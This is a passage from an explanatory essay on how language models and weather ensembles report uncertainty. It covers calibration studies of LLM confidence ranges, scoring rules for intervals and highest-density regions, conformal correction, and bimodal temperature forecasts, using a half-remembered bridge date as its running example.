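On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini had a 60% hit rate whether it was asked for 60% or 95%, so it was perfectly calibrated at the lower level and badly overconfident at the higher one. Step-by-step reasoning raised its hit rate to about 67% in medicine and 80% on MMLU, but the requested level still made almost no difference to the hit rate.

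Bahaj and colleagues also report that the width of a range had essentially no correlation with the requested confidence. This is weaker evidence than the flat hit rates, because the answers ran from single digits to trillions and a few huge ranges can dominate a correlation of this kind. Relative to the size of the numbers, the ranges were widest for finance, where the models did worst, and narrowest for MMLU, where they did best. So the models adjusted their ranges to the difficulty of the subject, but not to the requested confidence.

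In the last two columns, merging three ranges raised the medical hit rate from 60% to 71%, and merging nine ranges from different confidence levels raised it to 82%. The ranges must therefore have changed between replies, so the model can't always be recalling the same value and putting the same range around it.

Averaging lowered the hit rate by three or four points in medicine and on MMLU. If the ranges only shifted around within one bell-shaped peak, averaging should center them and, if anything, raise the hit rate. The drop is what you would expect if some replies jumped between separate values. For example, if a model gives 1873–1875 twice and 1925–1935 once, the average runs from about 1890 to 1895 and misses both candidates. But an occasional wild range from a belief with one peak would also lower the hit rate, so the drop is only a hint of several peaks.

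Giving GPT-4o-mini its own earlier ranges didn't help either. When it chose the best of three medical ranges, its hit rate stayed at about 61%, and when it proposed a new range after seeing them, the rate fell to 51%.

### When the range is fixed and the model supplies the confidence

The opposite procedure fixes the width of the range and asks the model how likely that range is to contain the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure in one part of a study of 11 models. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, and 79% of those answers were correct.

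LifeEval is a new test of the confidence that models assign to ranges. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. LifeEval is unusually clean because the questions vary in difficulty but not in type, and because Michael and colleagues could calculate the true probability for each guess from US life tables instead of inferring it from a limited number of hits and misses.

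When guesses had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. When they had to be within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, as people often are. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artifact, because if confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does.

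Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. The five reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%, while the six chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. Its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed with the width of the range.

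This is some evidence that models can attach sensible probabilities to ranges, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle half-remembered facts. Ages at death have one main peak for an adult of known age and sex, and the uncertainty comes from real variation in lifespans, whereas the uncertainty about the bridge comes from the model's memory. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

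Michael and colleagues required the models to give a probability for every option on the multiple-choice questions, but their main results use only the probability of the option the model rated most likely. They dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because their plan had no way to score them.

### What is known about the models of late 2026

All of these range tests used models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI scheduled o3 for removal from ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Releasebot, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. FermiEval's 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how current models would do. The results for reasoning models on LifeEval suggest that current models would do better, though how much better on recalled facts is unknown.

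It is simpler to test whether a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance. One possible measure is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

This rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers, while one that answers 20 correctly and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest gives 16, despite its far lower rate.

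The rate also treats each question as a choice between answering and declining, even when a model is only partly sure of the answer. Suppose a model recalls a date for each of 100 bridges, and each date has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives all the dates, about 40 are wrong, and its rate is 100% because it guessed on every question it didn't get right. If it declines every time, its rate is 0%, but an overseer never sees the 60 or so correct dates. A model that gave each date and said it had a 60% chance of being right would be more useful than either, but its rate would still be 100%, the same as if it had stated every date as fact.

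## What does a single range lose when the belief has two peaks?

A single range for the bridge can be perfectly calibrated and still hide the model's best answer. It also includes a 24-year gap that holds less than 5% of the probability, and it doesn't show how likely the memory is to be right. Better calibration doesn't fix these problems because they come from reporting a single range. For beliefs with one peak, and for some decisions, these problems matter little and a single range is the better choice.

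### The bridge belief as one range

The usual way to build a 90% range is to cut off 5% of the probability at each end, which gives an equal-tailed interval. For the bridge belief, this range runs from about 1873 to 1959. The most likely year, 1874, has a probability of 23% and is just inside the lower end. The midpoint, 1916, has a probability of about 0.5%, so a reader who takes the middle of the range as the best guess picks a year about 40 times less probable than 1874. The range also leaves out 1872 but includes 1930, which is less than a fifth as probable.

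A model with no information about the bridge could give the same range. If it assigned equal probability to every date from 1868 to 1964, cutting off 5% at each end would also leave 1873 to 1959. An overseer who sees only the range can't tell this model from one with partial information pointing to 1874.

The table compares this range with other ways of reporting the same belief. The lengths come from unrounded endpoints.

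| Report | Years | Total length in years | Chance that it contains the true date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed range | 1873–1959 | 86 | 90% |
| Shortest unbroken range | 1871–1948 | 77 | 90% |
| Range from a normal curve with the same mean and variance | 1844–1948 | 104 | 91% |
| Range for the recall component alone | 1872–1876 | 3 | 54% |
| Highest-density region | 1871–1877 and 1901–1959 | 63 | 90% |

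A program that stores only the belief's mean (1896) and standard deviation (about 32 years) keeps only the normal curve in the third row. The curve's range has good coverage, but mostly by luck. The curve puts 16% of its probability between 1844 and 1871, where the bridge belief has less than 0.5%, and its peak is in the gap between the two real peaks.

The fourth row shows the opposite mistake, a range around the recalled date alone. It looks precise, but when the memory is wrong, it misses the true date by about 55 years on average. Compromising between the two mistakes by widening the range around 1874 from 6 years to 20 raises its coverage only from 60% to 61%, because little probability lies just outside the peak.

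Two models with almost the same belief can also give very different ranges. If the recall component has a weight of 96% instead of 60%, the equal-tailed range ends in 1876. At 94%, the range ends in 1906, because the guess component now holds more than the 5% that the range can leave out at the top.

### Which ranges can a score reward?

A request for a 90% range is incomplete, since many ranges hold 90% of a belief. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) compares three ways to choose one. The equal-tailed interval leaves as much probability below it as above it. The shortest interval reaches the required probability in the least length. The modal interval has a fixed length and is placed where it captures the most probability. For a length of 6 years, the modal interval of the bridge belief is 1871 to 1877, with a probability of 60%.

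They ask which of these are elicitable. A kind of interval is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best average score only to a forecaster who reports the true interval of that kind. This matters for language models because developers train and compare them with scores. If no rule rewards the true shortest interval, training on a score can't be relied on to produce it.

The equal-tailed interval is elicitable, which means a scoring rule can make reporting it truthfully the best strategy. The standard rule is the interval score, which FermiEval uses and in which lower is better. For a 90% range of years, it adds 1 point for each year of length and 20 points for each year by which the range misses the answer. Moving the upper end one year later adds 1 point but removes 20 if the true date is later still, so it lowers the expected score only while the chance of a later date is above 1 in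 20. The best upper end therefore leaves a 5% chance of a later date, and by the same argument the best lower end leaves a 5% chance of an earlier one. This calculation doesn't depend on how the probability is distributed between the two ends, so knowing about a peak or a gap there doesn't improve a model's expected score.

A scoring rule can also elicit the modal interval. The rule gives one point if the true answer falls within a fixed distance of the stated midpoint and nothing otherwise. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only rule that works. It would lead a model to answer 1874 for the bridge, but the model would have to report its 60% confidence separately.

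The shortest interval isn't elicitable for several broad classes of beliefs. An example from Brehmer and Gneiting, with numbers filled in for a 90% range, shows why. Under belief A, the answer has a 90% chance of lying between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and a 10% chance of lying between 2 and 5. Belief B is the same except that it spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B.

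A mixture of the two beliefs, with 99.9% weight on A and 0.1% on B, puts slightly less than 90% of the probability between 0 and 1. The nearest extra probability is spread thinly between 1 and 2, so the shortest 90% interval jumps to "0 to 2". A report's average score changes only gradually as the weights change, because its score under a mixture is the weighted average of its scores under A and B. If a rule gives "0 to 1" a better average score than "0 to 2" under A, by any margin, it must also do so under mixtures close enough to A, where "0 to 1" is the wrong report. The rule can avoid this only by scoring the two reports equally under A, but then it doesn't reward the forecaster for choosing the shorter one.

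Under the interval score, the shortest range for the bridge belief, 1871 to 1948, has an average penalty of about 105 points. The equal-tailed range is nearly ten years longer but has an average penalty of about 100, so a model that honestly reported its shortest range would score worse. Reporting the recall component alone has a much larger penalty, about 440 points.

In *Forecast evaluation of quantiles, prediction intervals, and other set-valued functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2021) extend the question to cases with more than one correct report. If a belief is spread evenly over a century, every 90-year stretch of that century is a shortest 90% interval. They call reporting one of these intervals a selective forecast and reporting all of them an exhaustive forecast. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary can be elicitable in at most one of these senses. The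 shortest interval is elicitable in neither.

These results cover large classes of beliefs and don't quite settle the bridge case. Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether some rule works for mixtures of normal curves. Fissler and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no rule works for a broad class that includes such mixtures.

Economists have also tried to learn more from ranges by paying people for them. In *Efficient Interval Scoring Rules*, Schlag and van der Weele (2009) propose a rule that pays only if the answer falls inside the stated range, and pays less for wider ranges. They prove that when a belief has one peak, the chosen range contains that peak and at least a set share of the probability, however averse to risk the person is. If the set share is at least half, the range also contains the median. Under some further conditions, the range widens as the belief becomes noisier,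 so it reflects both the belief's location and its spread.

All of this relies on the belief having a single peak. Suppose the possible dates run from 1800 to 2000 and the set share is 50%, so the rule gives no points to ranges longer than 100 years. Someone assigns 45% probability to 1820, 45% to 1980, and spreads the other 10% evenly between them. No range that earns points contains both dates, so the best choice is a very narrow range around one of them. That range holds only about 45% of the probability, which is less than the rule guarantees for a single peak. It also misses the median, 1900, and makes the person look nearly certain.

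### Reports that leave out the gap

A highest-density region avoids the problem of the gap because it can be in several pieces. It is the smallest set of values that holds the required probability. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a simple way to find one, which is to draw the curve and lower a horizontal line until 90% of the area under the curve lies beneath the parts that rise above the line. For the bridge, the line first meets the spike at 1874 and later the hump around 1930. The resulting region is 1871 to 1877 and 1901 to 1959.

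The highest-density region is 27% shorter than the equal-tailed range, and the difference can be larger when both peaks are narrow. *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (2026) simulates outcomes on two tracks that are 3 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. One of its methods gives a single range across both tracks, and another gives a separate range for each. For a belief of this shape, an equal-tailed 90% range is about 3.8 units long, while the 90% highest-density region has a total length of about 2.0.

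Allowing gaps reduced size by similar amounts in experiments with statistical models. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, used two AI models that predict numbers from tables of data. In simulations with two peaks, sets that could have gaps were 15–57% shorter on average than unbroken ranges built from the same predictions, and both contained the true value at close to the target rate of 95%. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, report a simulation in which allowing gaps cut the average size from 4.82 to 2.07.

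Length understates the benefit for a know-or-guess belief, though. Most of the bridge region's 63 years come from the guess component, which is wide however the model reports it. Giving 1874 its own piece is the more useful change. But the region still doesn't show that the 6-year piece holds 60% of the probability and the 58-year piece only 30%. A reader could easily assume the longer piece is more probable, so the report should include each piece's probability.

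Highest-density regions also have an elicitation problem. Fissler and colleagues show that the smallest region isn't elicitable in the exhaustive sense if the possible beliefs include every split of probability between two values. Suppose the only candidates are 1874 and 1891. The smallest 90% set is 1874 alone if that date has at least 90% probability, and both dates if it has slightly less. A scoring rule that switches between these two reports at the right point must score them equally at exactly 90%, where only 1874 alone is correct. The defect is small in practice, so this proof is weaker evidence against regions than Brehmer and Gneiting's example is against shortest intervals.

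Someone willing to give up a fixed coverage level can also get around this with a simple scoring rule. The rule gives the model 1 point if its set contains the true date and subtracts 1/300 of a point for each year in the set. The model should then include every year with a probability above 1/300. For the bridge, those years are almost exactly the 90% region in the table. For another question, the same penalty might produce a set that holds 70% or 99% of the probability, so the model would have to state the percentage.

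FermiEval comes close to using regions with gaps, but Epstein and colleagues fill in the gaps before scoring and call the result the interval hull. Suppose a model can recall a length but not whether the unit is meters or kilometers, so it gives 55% to 10³ and 36% to 10⁶. Its 90% set contains just those two powers, but its hull also contains 10⁴ and 10⁵. The interval score penalizes the hull's full width, so this model gets the same score as one that gives all four powers equal probability. Epstein and colleagues also describe checking coverage against the set without filling in the gaps, but leaving a gap cannot improve their interval score.

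### Widening a range doesn't restore its shape

Epstein and colleagues' conformal correction moves both ends of every range outward by the same distance, calculated from questions with known answers. Suppose that a model reports only the recall component for the bridge, 1872.4 to 1875.6, and that the known questions all have the same pattern of errors. About 60% of the true dates are close to the recalled one, so to reach 90% coverage the correction must also include three quarters of the rest. This adds about 71 years at each end, giving a range from 1801 to 1947. The corrected range has the intended coverage, but it is 146 years long, and about half of it lies before 1871, when the bridge almost certainly hadn't opened. Because the method works only with the two endpoints, the corrected range can't reflect that the errors were nearly all on one side or that few of them were small.

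Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, separates these two kinds of error with a formula. Compare any set with the smallest set that has the required coverage. The extra length is

extra length = (actual coverage − required coverage) / *t* + shape error

where *t* is the height at which the horizontal line stops. The first term is the length that comes from covering too much or too little, and the second comes from including improbable values in place of probable ones. The equal-tailed range for the bridge has the right coverage, so the first term is zero and all 23 of its extra years are shape error. The conformal range also has the right coverage, and its shape error is about 83 years.

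Ohn proves that calibration can correct the coverage even when the estimated distribution is badly wrong, but the shape of the set still depends on how accurate that estimate is. Calibrating on more known answers can't recover two peaks from a range that didn't record them. *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) notes that a popular conformal method that starts from equal-tailed ranges can place its ranges away from the highest-density region when a distribution is skewed or has several peaks.

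Calibration is more useful when it starts from a distribution. *CD-split and HPD-split* (Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern, 2020) describes a method that adjusts how far to lower the horizontal line instead of how far to move the ends of a range. One application in the paper is estimating a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from its brightness and color. These estimates often have several peaks. For each past case, HPD-split calculates how much of the predicted probability lies at values rated no more likely than the true answer, then uses these results to set the line for new cases.

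For the bridge, suppose the model has both components in the right places but gives its memory too much weight, 90% instead of 60%. Its own 90% region would leave out most of the hump around 1930. Lowering the line until the coverage is right gives about 1870–1878 and 1902–1958, which is close to the correct region. If the model had reported a single normal curve around 1874, lowering the line would only have widened the range around that date, back to 1801–1947. Including even an approximate guess component is therefore much more useful than leaving it out, because calibration can correct a component's weight but can't add a missing component.

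### When one range is enough

Some decisions depend only on an extreme value. Suppose an inspector has to plan for the oldest age the bridge could reasonably have. "It opened in 1873 or later, 95%" is enough for that, however many peaks the belief has. This limit is a single quantile, which is elicitable if it is unique. The inspector needs to choose the level in advance, because the 99% limit can't be worked out from the 95% one.

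A single range is also enough for most beliefs with one peak. If the belief is also symmetric, the equal-tailed interval, the shortest interval and the highest-density region are all the same. The paint estimate roughly fits this description on a logarithmic scale. A single range can also be enough for a belief with two components if one of them has nearly all the weight. With 97% on the recall component, the equal-tailed 90% range for the bridge is 1872 to 1876, and reporting only that range loses little.

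Equal-tailed ranges also don't depend on the choice of scale, which Brehmer and Gneiting give as a reason to prefer them to shortest ranges. If the middle estimate for the paint is 1,000 liters, the equal-tailed 90% range is about 140 to 7,200 liters, whether the model works in liters or in logarithms of liters. The shortest range is the same on the logarithmic scale, but in liters it is about 12 to 4,600. Highest-density regions also depend on the scale, since for a belief with one peak they are the shortest range. Someone who asks for a shortest range or a highest-density region should therefore specify the scale.

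Finally, an overseer can sometimes use only an answer and its confidence. Suppose an editor will print any date that has at least a 95% chance of being right to within three years, and will otherwise send someone to the archive. Given "1874, 60%", the editor will send someone, with or without a fallback range. The range becomes useful once that person is at the archive, with a century of local newspapers to search and no index, because they can try 1874 first and then the decades around 1930.

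## How do weather forecasters handle forecasts that split into groups?

Weather forecasters run the same forecast many times, so they can see when the runs split into groups. They can then keep the groups or smooth them into a single curve. About one in ten European temperature forecasts for up to five weeks ahead appears to have two peaks, and in some regions more than three in ten do. There is much less evidence that the observed temperatures then fall near one peak or the other. Repeated answers from a language model resemble these runs, and several of the meteorologists' warnings apply to them. But forecasters design their runs to differ in ways that reflect the likely errors, which nobody does for a model's repeated answers.

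### Why the members separate

A weather model calculates the future atmosphere from an estimate of the present one. Both the estimate and the model contain errors, and small errors grow over time, so the members of an ensemble start from slightly different estimates. Some differences hardly matter, so the choice of differences is important. Bertossa and colleagues explain that the European Centre (ECMWF) chooses some of these differences by calculating which small changes will spread the members furthest apart over a set period.

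Forecasters aim for a reliable ensemble. *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Large-Ensemble Subseasonal Forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2024) describes a perfectly reliable ensemble as one in which the members and the observation come from the same probability distribution. The observation is then like one more member, so with 50 members it should be warmer or colder than all of them only about 4% of the time (2 cases in 51). In practice, the observation falls outside the range more often because the members tend to stay too close together.

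Usually the members drift apart gradually. They split into groups when a small difference determines which of two very different things happens. Bertossa and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that forms in some members but not in others. In members where it forms, it carries warm air to the area east of it, while in the others the temperature there stays about the same. Near the Gulf Stream, wind direction could have a similar effect, because warm and cold water lie close together and the air takes on the temperature of the water it has crossed.

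Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes more systematically in a follow-up, *Bimodality in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-Meter Temperature*. They recorded which members were in the colder group at each place and time, combined the forecasts that split in the same way, and compared the weather in the colder and warmer groups. In a typical South American case, a forecast made on August 10, 2017 for nine days later, one group of members had high pressure wrapping around the Andes and drawing cold air up from the south. The other group did not, and the middle of the continent was much warmer.

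The evidence is strongest for the Southern Ocean, where the split seems to be between open water and sea ice. The warmer peak was nearly always close to freezing in every season, while the colder peak changed with the seasons. A chance gap between ensemble members could occur at any temperature, so it wouldn't explain why the warmer peak stays near freezing all year.

The explanation for the North Atlantic is less settled. The 2022 preprint linked the splits to large atmospheric waves breaking near the Gulf Stream, but the published version, *Coherent Bimodal Events in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-m Temperature* (Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2023), linked them to shifts in a persistent area of high pressure. The preprint's events included only about 10% of the two-peaked forecasts for the second and third weeks, so the causes of most splits are still unknown.

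### Turning 50 temperatures into a curve

An ensemble is a list of numbers, and forecasters have to turn it into a distribution before they can give a probability for every temperature. Meteorologists call this dressing the ensemble. The method they choose can create, blur or remove peaks in the distribution.

Suppose 30 of an ensemble's 50 members predict temperatures around −2 °C at a place near the edge of the sea ice, and the other 20 predict around −14 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C within each group. The simplest method is to fit a normal curve with the whole ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The mean is −6.8 °C and the standard deviation is about 6.1 °C, so the curve peaks at a temperature that almost no member predicts.

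A kernel density estimate instead puts a small bell curve on each member and averages them:

p(T) = (1/n) · Σ N(T; Tᵢ, h²)

Here Tᵢ is the temperature in member i, n is the number of members, and h is the bandwidth, which is the standard deviation of each small curve. A narrow bandwidth produces many false peaks, and a very wide one merges real peaks. Bertossa and colleagues set the bandwidth with Scott's rule. A common version of the rule multiplies the ensemble's standard deviation by n to the power −1/5, which gives about 2.8 °C in the example.

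That is nearly twice the spread within each group. The rule treats the distance between the groups as ordinary spread, so it smooths too much when there are two peaks. The table shows how much probability each method puts in the gap between the groups.

| Curve fitted to the 50 members | Peaks | Probability between −10 and −5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| One normal curve | 1 | 32% |
| Kernel density estimate with Scott's rule | 2 | 14% |
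| One normal curve for each group | 2 | 1.5% |

Moskaitis and Hansen (2004), in *A simple model study of regime transition predictability*, point out that when an ensemble has two peaks, the best way to choose a single-number forecast isn't obvious. The mean has the smallest expected squared error, but in the example the temperature will almost certainly be several degrees away from it. A forecast of −2 °C will be about right 60% of the time and wrong by about 12 °C the rest.

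Bayesian model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues introduced for ensembles in 2005, learns from past forecasts how much to trust each member. For temperature, the forecast has the form

p(T) = Σ wᵢ · N(T; aᵢ + bᵢTᵢ, σ²)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts of temperature in Santiago de Chile* (2018) describes how to fit it. A regression of past observations on each member's past forecasts gives aᵢ and bᵢ, which correct that member's usual errors. The weights and the width σ are then the values that make the past observations most probable. If two members come from different weather models and both have good records, the forecast can have two peaks whenever they disagree.

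The weights are less useful when the members are interchangeable, like the 50 perturbed ECMWF members, because no member is consistently more accurate than the others. Jobst (2024), in *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, notes that the usual solution is to give all interchangeable members the same weight and the same correction. The formula then becomes a kernel density estimate whose bandwidth comes from past errors instead of the spread of the current members.

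### How common are two peaks?

Bertossa and colleagues applied a three-part test to ECMWF temperature forecasts from December 2015 to January 2021. Each forecast had 50 members and ran for 46 days, with a new one every Monday and Thursday. They counted a forecast as having two peaks if it met all three conditions:

- its kernel density estimate had two maxima with a minimum between them
- at least five members were on each side of the minimum
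- the density at one or both maxima was more than 1.18 times the density at the minimum.

The thresholds were chosen by testing them on thousands of artificial 50-member ensembles drawn from distributions of known shape. When the only requirement was two maxima, the test wrongly found two peaks in about 20% of samples from a single normal curve. Requiring all three conditions lowered this to about 5%. The test caught nearly every equal mixture of two normal curves whose centers were more than four standard deviations apart, but it was unreliable when they were two to four standard deviations apart.

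On average over the globe, 9.1% of forecasts had two peaks in the first week, 10.2% in the second and third weeks, and 8.9% in the fourth and fifth. In some places, such as central South America and around the Antarctic Peninsula, the rate was over 30%. Two peaks were more common in winter and over the oceans. The peaks were further apart over land, where they were separated by around 15 °C in parts of Canada and northern Russia. The density at a peak was up to four times the density at the minimum between them, and the ensemble mean was usually near that minimum.

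The global figures look less impressive once false positives are considered. Suppose the test catches every two-peaked forecast and also flags 5% of the others. If it flags 10% of all forecasts, only about half of the flagged forecasts have two peaks. In regions where it flags 30%, about seven in eight do. The regional results are therefore much better evidence than the global average, though skewed distributions with one peak may raise the false-positive rate above 5% in some regions.

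The gaps, however, are probably deeper than Bertossa and colleagues reported, because they measured them on curves already smoothed using Scott's rule. In the ice-edge example, the smoothed density at the higher peak is a little under four times the density at the minimum, even though almost nothing lies between the two groups.

Showing both peaks can make a large difference to a warning. Bertossa and colleagues report that in southern Australia in summer, 15–20% of forecasts had two peaks, about 10 °C apart on average. Suppose that half the members are around 30 °C and half around 40 °C, again with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C in each group. Suppose also that the risk of wildfire is high above 38 °C. The two groups give a 45% chance of passing that threshold, but a single normal curve gives 28%. The normal curve also gives a 4% chance of more than 44 °C, which is very unlikely based on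 the two groups.

### Do observed temperatures follow the peaks?

This survey describes only the forecasts. A forecast's members could split into two groups even if the real atmosphere has no such tendency, for example because the weather model switches too sharply between ice and open water. Bertossa and colleagues left the comparison with observations to a future study, and the 2022 follow-up compared the groups of members with each other, not with observed temperatures.

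An older test against observations found almost no benefit from allowing several peaks. In *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?*, Jewson (2003) used a year of 51-member ECMWF forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, made up to ten days ahead. He adjusted the ensembles to fit the observed temperatures, then turned them into probability forecasts using either a normal curve or kernels, which allow several peaks. The two versions gave the observations almost the same probability. The kernel version was very slightly better at the longest lead times, but the difference could have been due to chance.

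Jewson concluded that either the uncertainty was close to a normal distribution or the ensemble failed to predict how it differed from one. He also showed a forecast whose kernel curve had several peaks and warned against taking them seriously. The same bandwidth was used for every day of the year, so when the members were unusually far apart, it was too narrow to smooth over the gaps between them.

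This is good evidence about Heathrow but weak evidence about the Southern Ocean. Jewson tested only one site, on land. Bertossa and colleagues found the most splits in the second and third weeks of a forecast, and Jewson's forecasts covered only the first few days of that period. He also tested the models on the same year of data that he used to fit them, because a year was too short to divide. *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law* (2025) also supports normal curves. It compares two-day forecasts of high-altitude wind with later estimates of the actual wind, and finds that the forecasts were nearly calibrated and close to normal. Neither study rules out two peaks in the places and weeks where ensembles split most often.

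### What a flat histogram leaves open

The standard check on an ensemble is a rank histogram. For each forecast, forecasters rank the observation among the members and record its position. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, and if the ensemble is reliable, observations should fall in each equally often over many forecasts. For a forecast given as a probability curve, the equivalent is the probability integral transform, which is the probability the forecast gave to the observed value or anything lower. Over many reliable forecasts, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

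*Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) explains the other shapes. A U shape indicates too little spread, because too many observations fall at or beyond the ends of the forecast. A hump in the middle indicates too much spread, and a slope indicates forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

The histogram can sometimes show that a forecast is missing a peak. If a forecaster kept using one normal curve for weather like the ice-edge example, the transform values would cluster around 0.12 and 0.79, with few in between. But this works only if the peaks are arranged similarly in most forecasts. If the larger group is colder in some forecasts and warmer in others, the clusters move and blur together.

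A flat histogram also doesn't prove that the peaks in a forecast are real, because it pools all the forecasts. Suppose an ensemble always puts 25 members in a cold group and 25 in a warm group, but the observation always belongs to the cold group in winter and the warm group in summer. The winter observations fill the lower half of the histogram and the summer observations fill the upper half, so the total is flat even though half the members are in the wrong group each season. Separate histograms for winter and summer would show the error, but a forecaster has to think of splitting the data by season. The "unfocused" forecaster in the simulation at the start, who adds a false component on a random side, is harder to catch because there is no obvious way to split the data.

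A more direct test would look only at forecasts that appear to have two peaks and count how often the observation falls in the gap. In the ice-edge example, out of 100 such forecasts, one or two observations should fall between −10 and −5 °C if the groups are real, and about 32 if the normal curve is right. This test wouldn't show whether the groups have the right weights. That would require checking whether the observation falls in the warm group about 60% of the time when that group contains 60% of the members.

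### Newer mixtures and AI ensembles

Recent work has used mixtures to improve forecasts, though not always because the weather has two likely outcomes. Jobst predicted temperatures a day ahead at 280 stations in Germany with a mixture of two normal curves, whose weights could change from day to day. One curve came from the 50 perturbed members and the other from the control run, which starts from the best estimate of the present weather. With temperature forecasts as its only input, the mixture did slightly better than a comparable one-curve method. A version that could also choose from other weather variables did significantly better than all the alternatives, including a one-curve method with the same choice of variables.

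The two curves represent two sources of information, the control run and the average of the other members, rather than two scenarios such as ice and open water. The two sources are usually close a day ahead, so the mixture probably has one peak on most days. Even with one peak, a mixture can help by giving the forecast a longer tail on one side. Jobst's result therefore supports using more flexible curves but gives little evidence of how often temperatures have two peaks.

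Trained AI models need much less computing power for each run than physics-based models, which makes large ensembles easier to produce. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) combined an AI ensemble from ECMWF with a physics-based ensemble from the Met Office. For each of 41 temperatures from −10 to 30 °C, they calculated the share of each ensemble's members that exceeded it, then averaged the two shares, giving 80% of the weight to the more accurate ensemble. The blend was more accurate than either ensemble alone at every lead time from one to five days.

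An average of this kind is a mixture, so if one ensemble clusters around 5 °C and the other around 12 °C, the blend has two peaks. The weights reflect which ensemble has been more accurate. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also tried correcting the blend afterwards by fitting a normal curve, which would merge any separate peaks into one. Correcting the forecasts both before and after blending improved overall accuracy. That improvement doesn't show that any lost peaks were false, because one of the main measures was the CRPS, which Bertossa and colleagues found to be only weakly sensitive to gaps between peaks.

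The diversity of the blended ensembles mattered as well as their accuracy, because adding members helps much less if they all make the same mistake. ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles made similar errors, so blending them with each other worked less well than blending either with the Met Office ensemble.

### Is a set of sampled answers an ensemble?

A language model can answer the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Asked 50 times when the bridge opened, the model in the bridge example might give 1874 or a nearby year about 30 times and scattered later dates the other 20. These answers resemble a 50-member ensemble, but treating them as one may be a mistake.

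Samples from a language model can also show false peaks. Even with 50 members, a test that looked only for two maxima wrongly found them in one in five bell curves, and researchers often take far fewer samples from a language model. Small samples can also miss real peaks. An answer with a 5% probability will be absent from eight samples about two times in three. The rule of at least five members in each group indicates roughly how many samples are needed. For the bridge belief, the chance of getting at least five samples from each component is only 20% with ten samples but 95% with 20.

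The smoothing method does not transfer well to the bridge date. Temperatures near the ice edge form two groups of similar width, but the recall component for the bridge has a standard deviation of 1 year and the guess component has one of 25 years. With 50 samples, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of about 14 years. The resulting curve has only about 10% of its probability within three years of 1874, compared with 60% in the original belief. Counting answers that agree to within a few years would preserve the recalled date much better, as would fitting a mixture whose components can have different widths.

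Too little spread is likely to be a problem for both weather ensembles and repeated samples from a language model, but for different reasons. Forecasters know that their estimate of the present weather is wrong, so they vary it by about as much as it might be wrong. When someone samples a language model, the question, the training data and the model's parameters all stay the same. If the training data included the date 1891 from an unreliable source and never included the correct date, the model might output 1891 in all 50 samples. That agreement would not make the source any more reliable.

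The frequencies also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the language model favors its most probable next word or piece of a word. Suppose two answers differ in only one such piece, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at the standard setting of 1. A setting of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first answer then appears in 69% of samples at a setting of 0.5, and in 88% at 0.2. A share of 88% might therefore reflect the setting as much as the model's confidence in the answer.

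Weather forecasters also choose how large to make their perturbations, but they can compare the resulting spread with observations every day. A researcher could run a similar check on a language model by collecting a few thousand bridges with known opening dates, sampling 50 answers for each, and making a rank histogram of the true dates, with ties broken at random when a sample gives the right year. A strong U shape would show that the samples have too little spread. Raising the sampling temperature might correct the average spread, but it would be a poor way to recover an alternative that the model gives almost no probability.

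A closer equivalent of an ensemble would vary whatever might have caused the error. For a half-remembered date, this could mean giving the model different background documents, asking about the fact in another way, or asking models with different training data. Using several models resembles blending weather models, and would have the same weakness if they had all learned the date from the same web page. Nobody would know in advance how much variation to introduce, so the share of answers that give 1874 would still need checking against known dates before anyone could treat it as a probability.

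## Which scoring rules reward an honest report with several peaks?

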